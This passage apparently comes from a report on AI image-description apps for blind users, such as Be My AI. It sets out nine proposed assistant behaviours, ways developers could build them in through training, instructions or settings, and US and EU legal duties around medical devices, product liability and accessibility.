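Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues concluded from their diary study that models describe pictures well but lack a separate "visual assistant" skill. They break this skill into nine behaviours, shown here with shortened versions of their examples.

| Behaviour | What the tool should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral factual communication | Leave out opinions and emotional language unless the user asks for them | "A slice of pepperoni pizza", not a delicious-looking one |
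| Adaptive communication protocols | Agree early on how much detail to give and which signals to use | Ask whether the user prefers one sentence or several |
| Goal-oriented collaboration | Find out the user's goal, confirm it and give only what serves it | In a kitchen, ask which cooking task she wants help with |
| Content quality guidance | Explain how to improve the picture in terms a blind person can follow | Have her turn a can slowly until a sound plays |
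| Comprehensive information provision | Offer a best guess with a caveat instead of leaving out uncertain details | It appears to be chocolate cake, but check the label for nuts |
| Contextual self-awareness | Adapt to the user's abilities and situation | Switch to hands-free listening while she is eating |
| Privacy protection | Point out private details and help keep them out of the picture | Suggest moving the camera down to leave out an address |
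| Transparent uncertainty handling | State how confident the answer is | Moderately confident the fruit is ripe, so feel and smell it |
| Graceful handoff | Direct the user to a better source when the tool lacks the knowledge | Suggest a specialist or the maker's manual |

Seven of the nine behaviours draw on the diary study, and the other two, privacy protection and graceful handoff, come from earlier research. All nine are informed proposals, because the app in the study was not built around them and the researchers did not test whether adding them would reduce errors.

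A caveat protects a blind person only if she can do the check it recommends. She can follow the advice about fruit by touch and smell, but the advice about cake depends on reading a printed label, which is the kind of text that the app in the study often got wrong.

The safeguard in the privacy example comes too late if the model runs on a company's servers, because the app has already sent the image. Developers would need a smaller model on the phone to check for addresses before the app sends anything.

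Two of the behaviours can also conflict. Offering a best guess about everything relevant helps with the colour of a shirt, but a guess about a blurred dose may harm the user. As with the threshold for abstaining, the tool has to apply the stricter behaviour when a mistake would be serious, but the list does not specify how serious the mistake must be.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues identify three points at which the behaviours could enter a product. The first is training, for which developers could collect successful conversations between blind people and apps or human assistants, noting the setting of each conversation and why it worked. However, it is hard to tell which conversations succeeded. Users of Be My AI called most of theirs successful, including some in which they had accepted a wrong answer, and a model trained on those examples would learn to repeat the mistakes. Someone who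 can see the picture should therefore check each conversation before it is used for training.

The second place to add safeguards is in the standing instructions that an app sends to its model. Most app developers cannot afford to train a model, but any developer can use these instructions to describe the nine behaviours and give examples. This should work best for tone, length and asking about the user's goal. It is less promising for handling uncertainty, because Moon found that permission to abstain made models decline more often without making them much more responsive to how confident they needed to be.

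The third safeguard is user settings, such as the level of detail for each type of task or stricter privacy protection in certain places. One participant in *Say It My Way* wanted a "hurry button" that would cut the reply about his shirt to "no stain, it's good to go". That is sensible for clothes, but for medicines it should shorten the description of the box and keep the warning that the strength is blurred.

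### Legal duties

The laws that apply to an AI description tool depend largely on what its maker intends it to do. In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing a condition or treating a disease. The Food and Drug Administration can infer this intention from the product's design and marketing, so the terms of service alone do not determine it.

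Federal regulations define an electronic vision aid as a device with a medical purpose that turns images into sound or touch for people with impaired vision. A talking camera app resembles this description, though its maker could argue that the app's purpose is everyday access to information. Classifying Be My AI as an electronic vision aid would not necessarily lead anyone to check how often it misreads a dose, because these aids are in the lowest risk class and companies can generally sell them without prior FDA review.

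The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for medical purposes, which include compensating for a disability. That wording could apply to a tool that partly substitutes for sight. But the maker's labels, instructions and advertising determine the intended purpose, so a company that promotes its app for menus and clothes and warns against using it for medicines could reasonably argue that the regulation does not apply.

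The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product and the particular needs of the group it is meant for. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract, and according to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Since companies know that blind people read medicine labels with these tools, a clause telling them not to may offer companies limited protection.

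A company could still argue that a wrong dose is bad information, not a defective product. The preamble excludes information as such, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. Software that generates an answer about a particular box is quite different from a newspaper column, and the courts have yet to decide how far the ruling applies to such software. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

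The EU's AI Act requires companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, in a form that meets accessibility requirements. Its stricter duties on accuracy and human oversight apply to high-risk systems. Reading labels is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a description tool would generally face these duties only if it were a medical device that needed outside assessment or had a use that is on the list, such as inferring emotions from people's faces. The preamble distinguishes between detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, and inferring an emotion from it, so a tool is on safer legal ground describing a child as smiling than as happy.

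Accessibility laws mainly affect the information that blind people might otherwise need an AI tool to describe. The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 to products and services such as smartphones, online shops and consumer banking. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires pharmacies to communicate effectively with disabled customers unless this would be an undue burden. Neither law gives blind people a right to an accurate AI description, but both can reduce how often they need one. A pharmacy can often choose how to meet its duty, and may read a label aloud at the counter instead of supplying an audible label for use at home. The U.S. Access Board has published best practices for accessible prescription labels, including audible ones, but pharmacies do not have to follow them.
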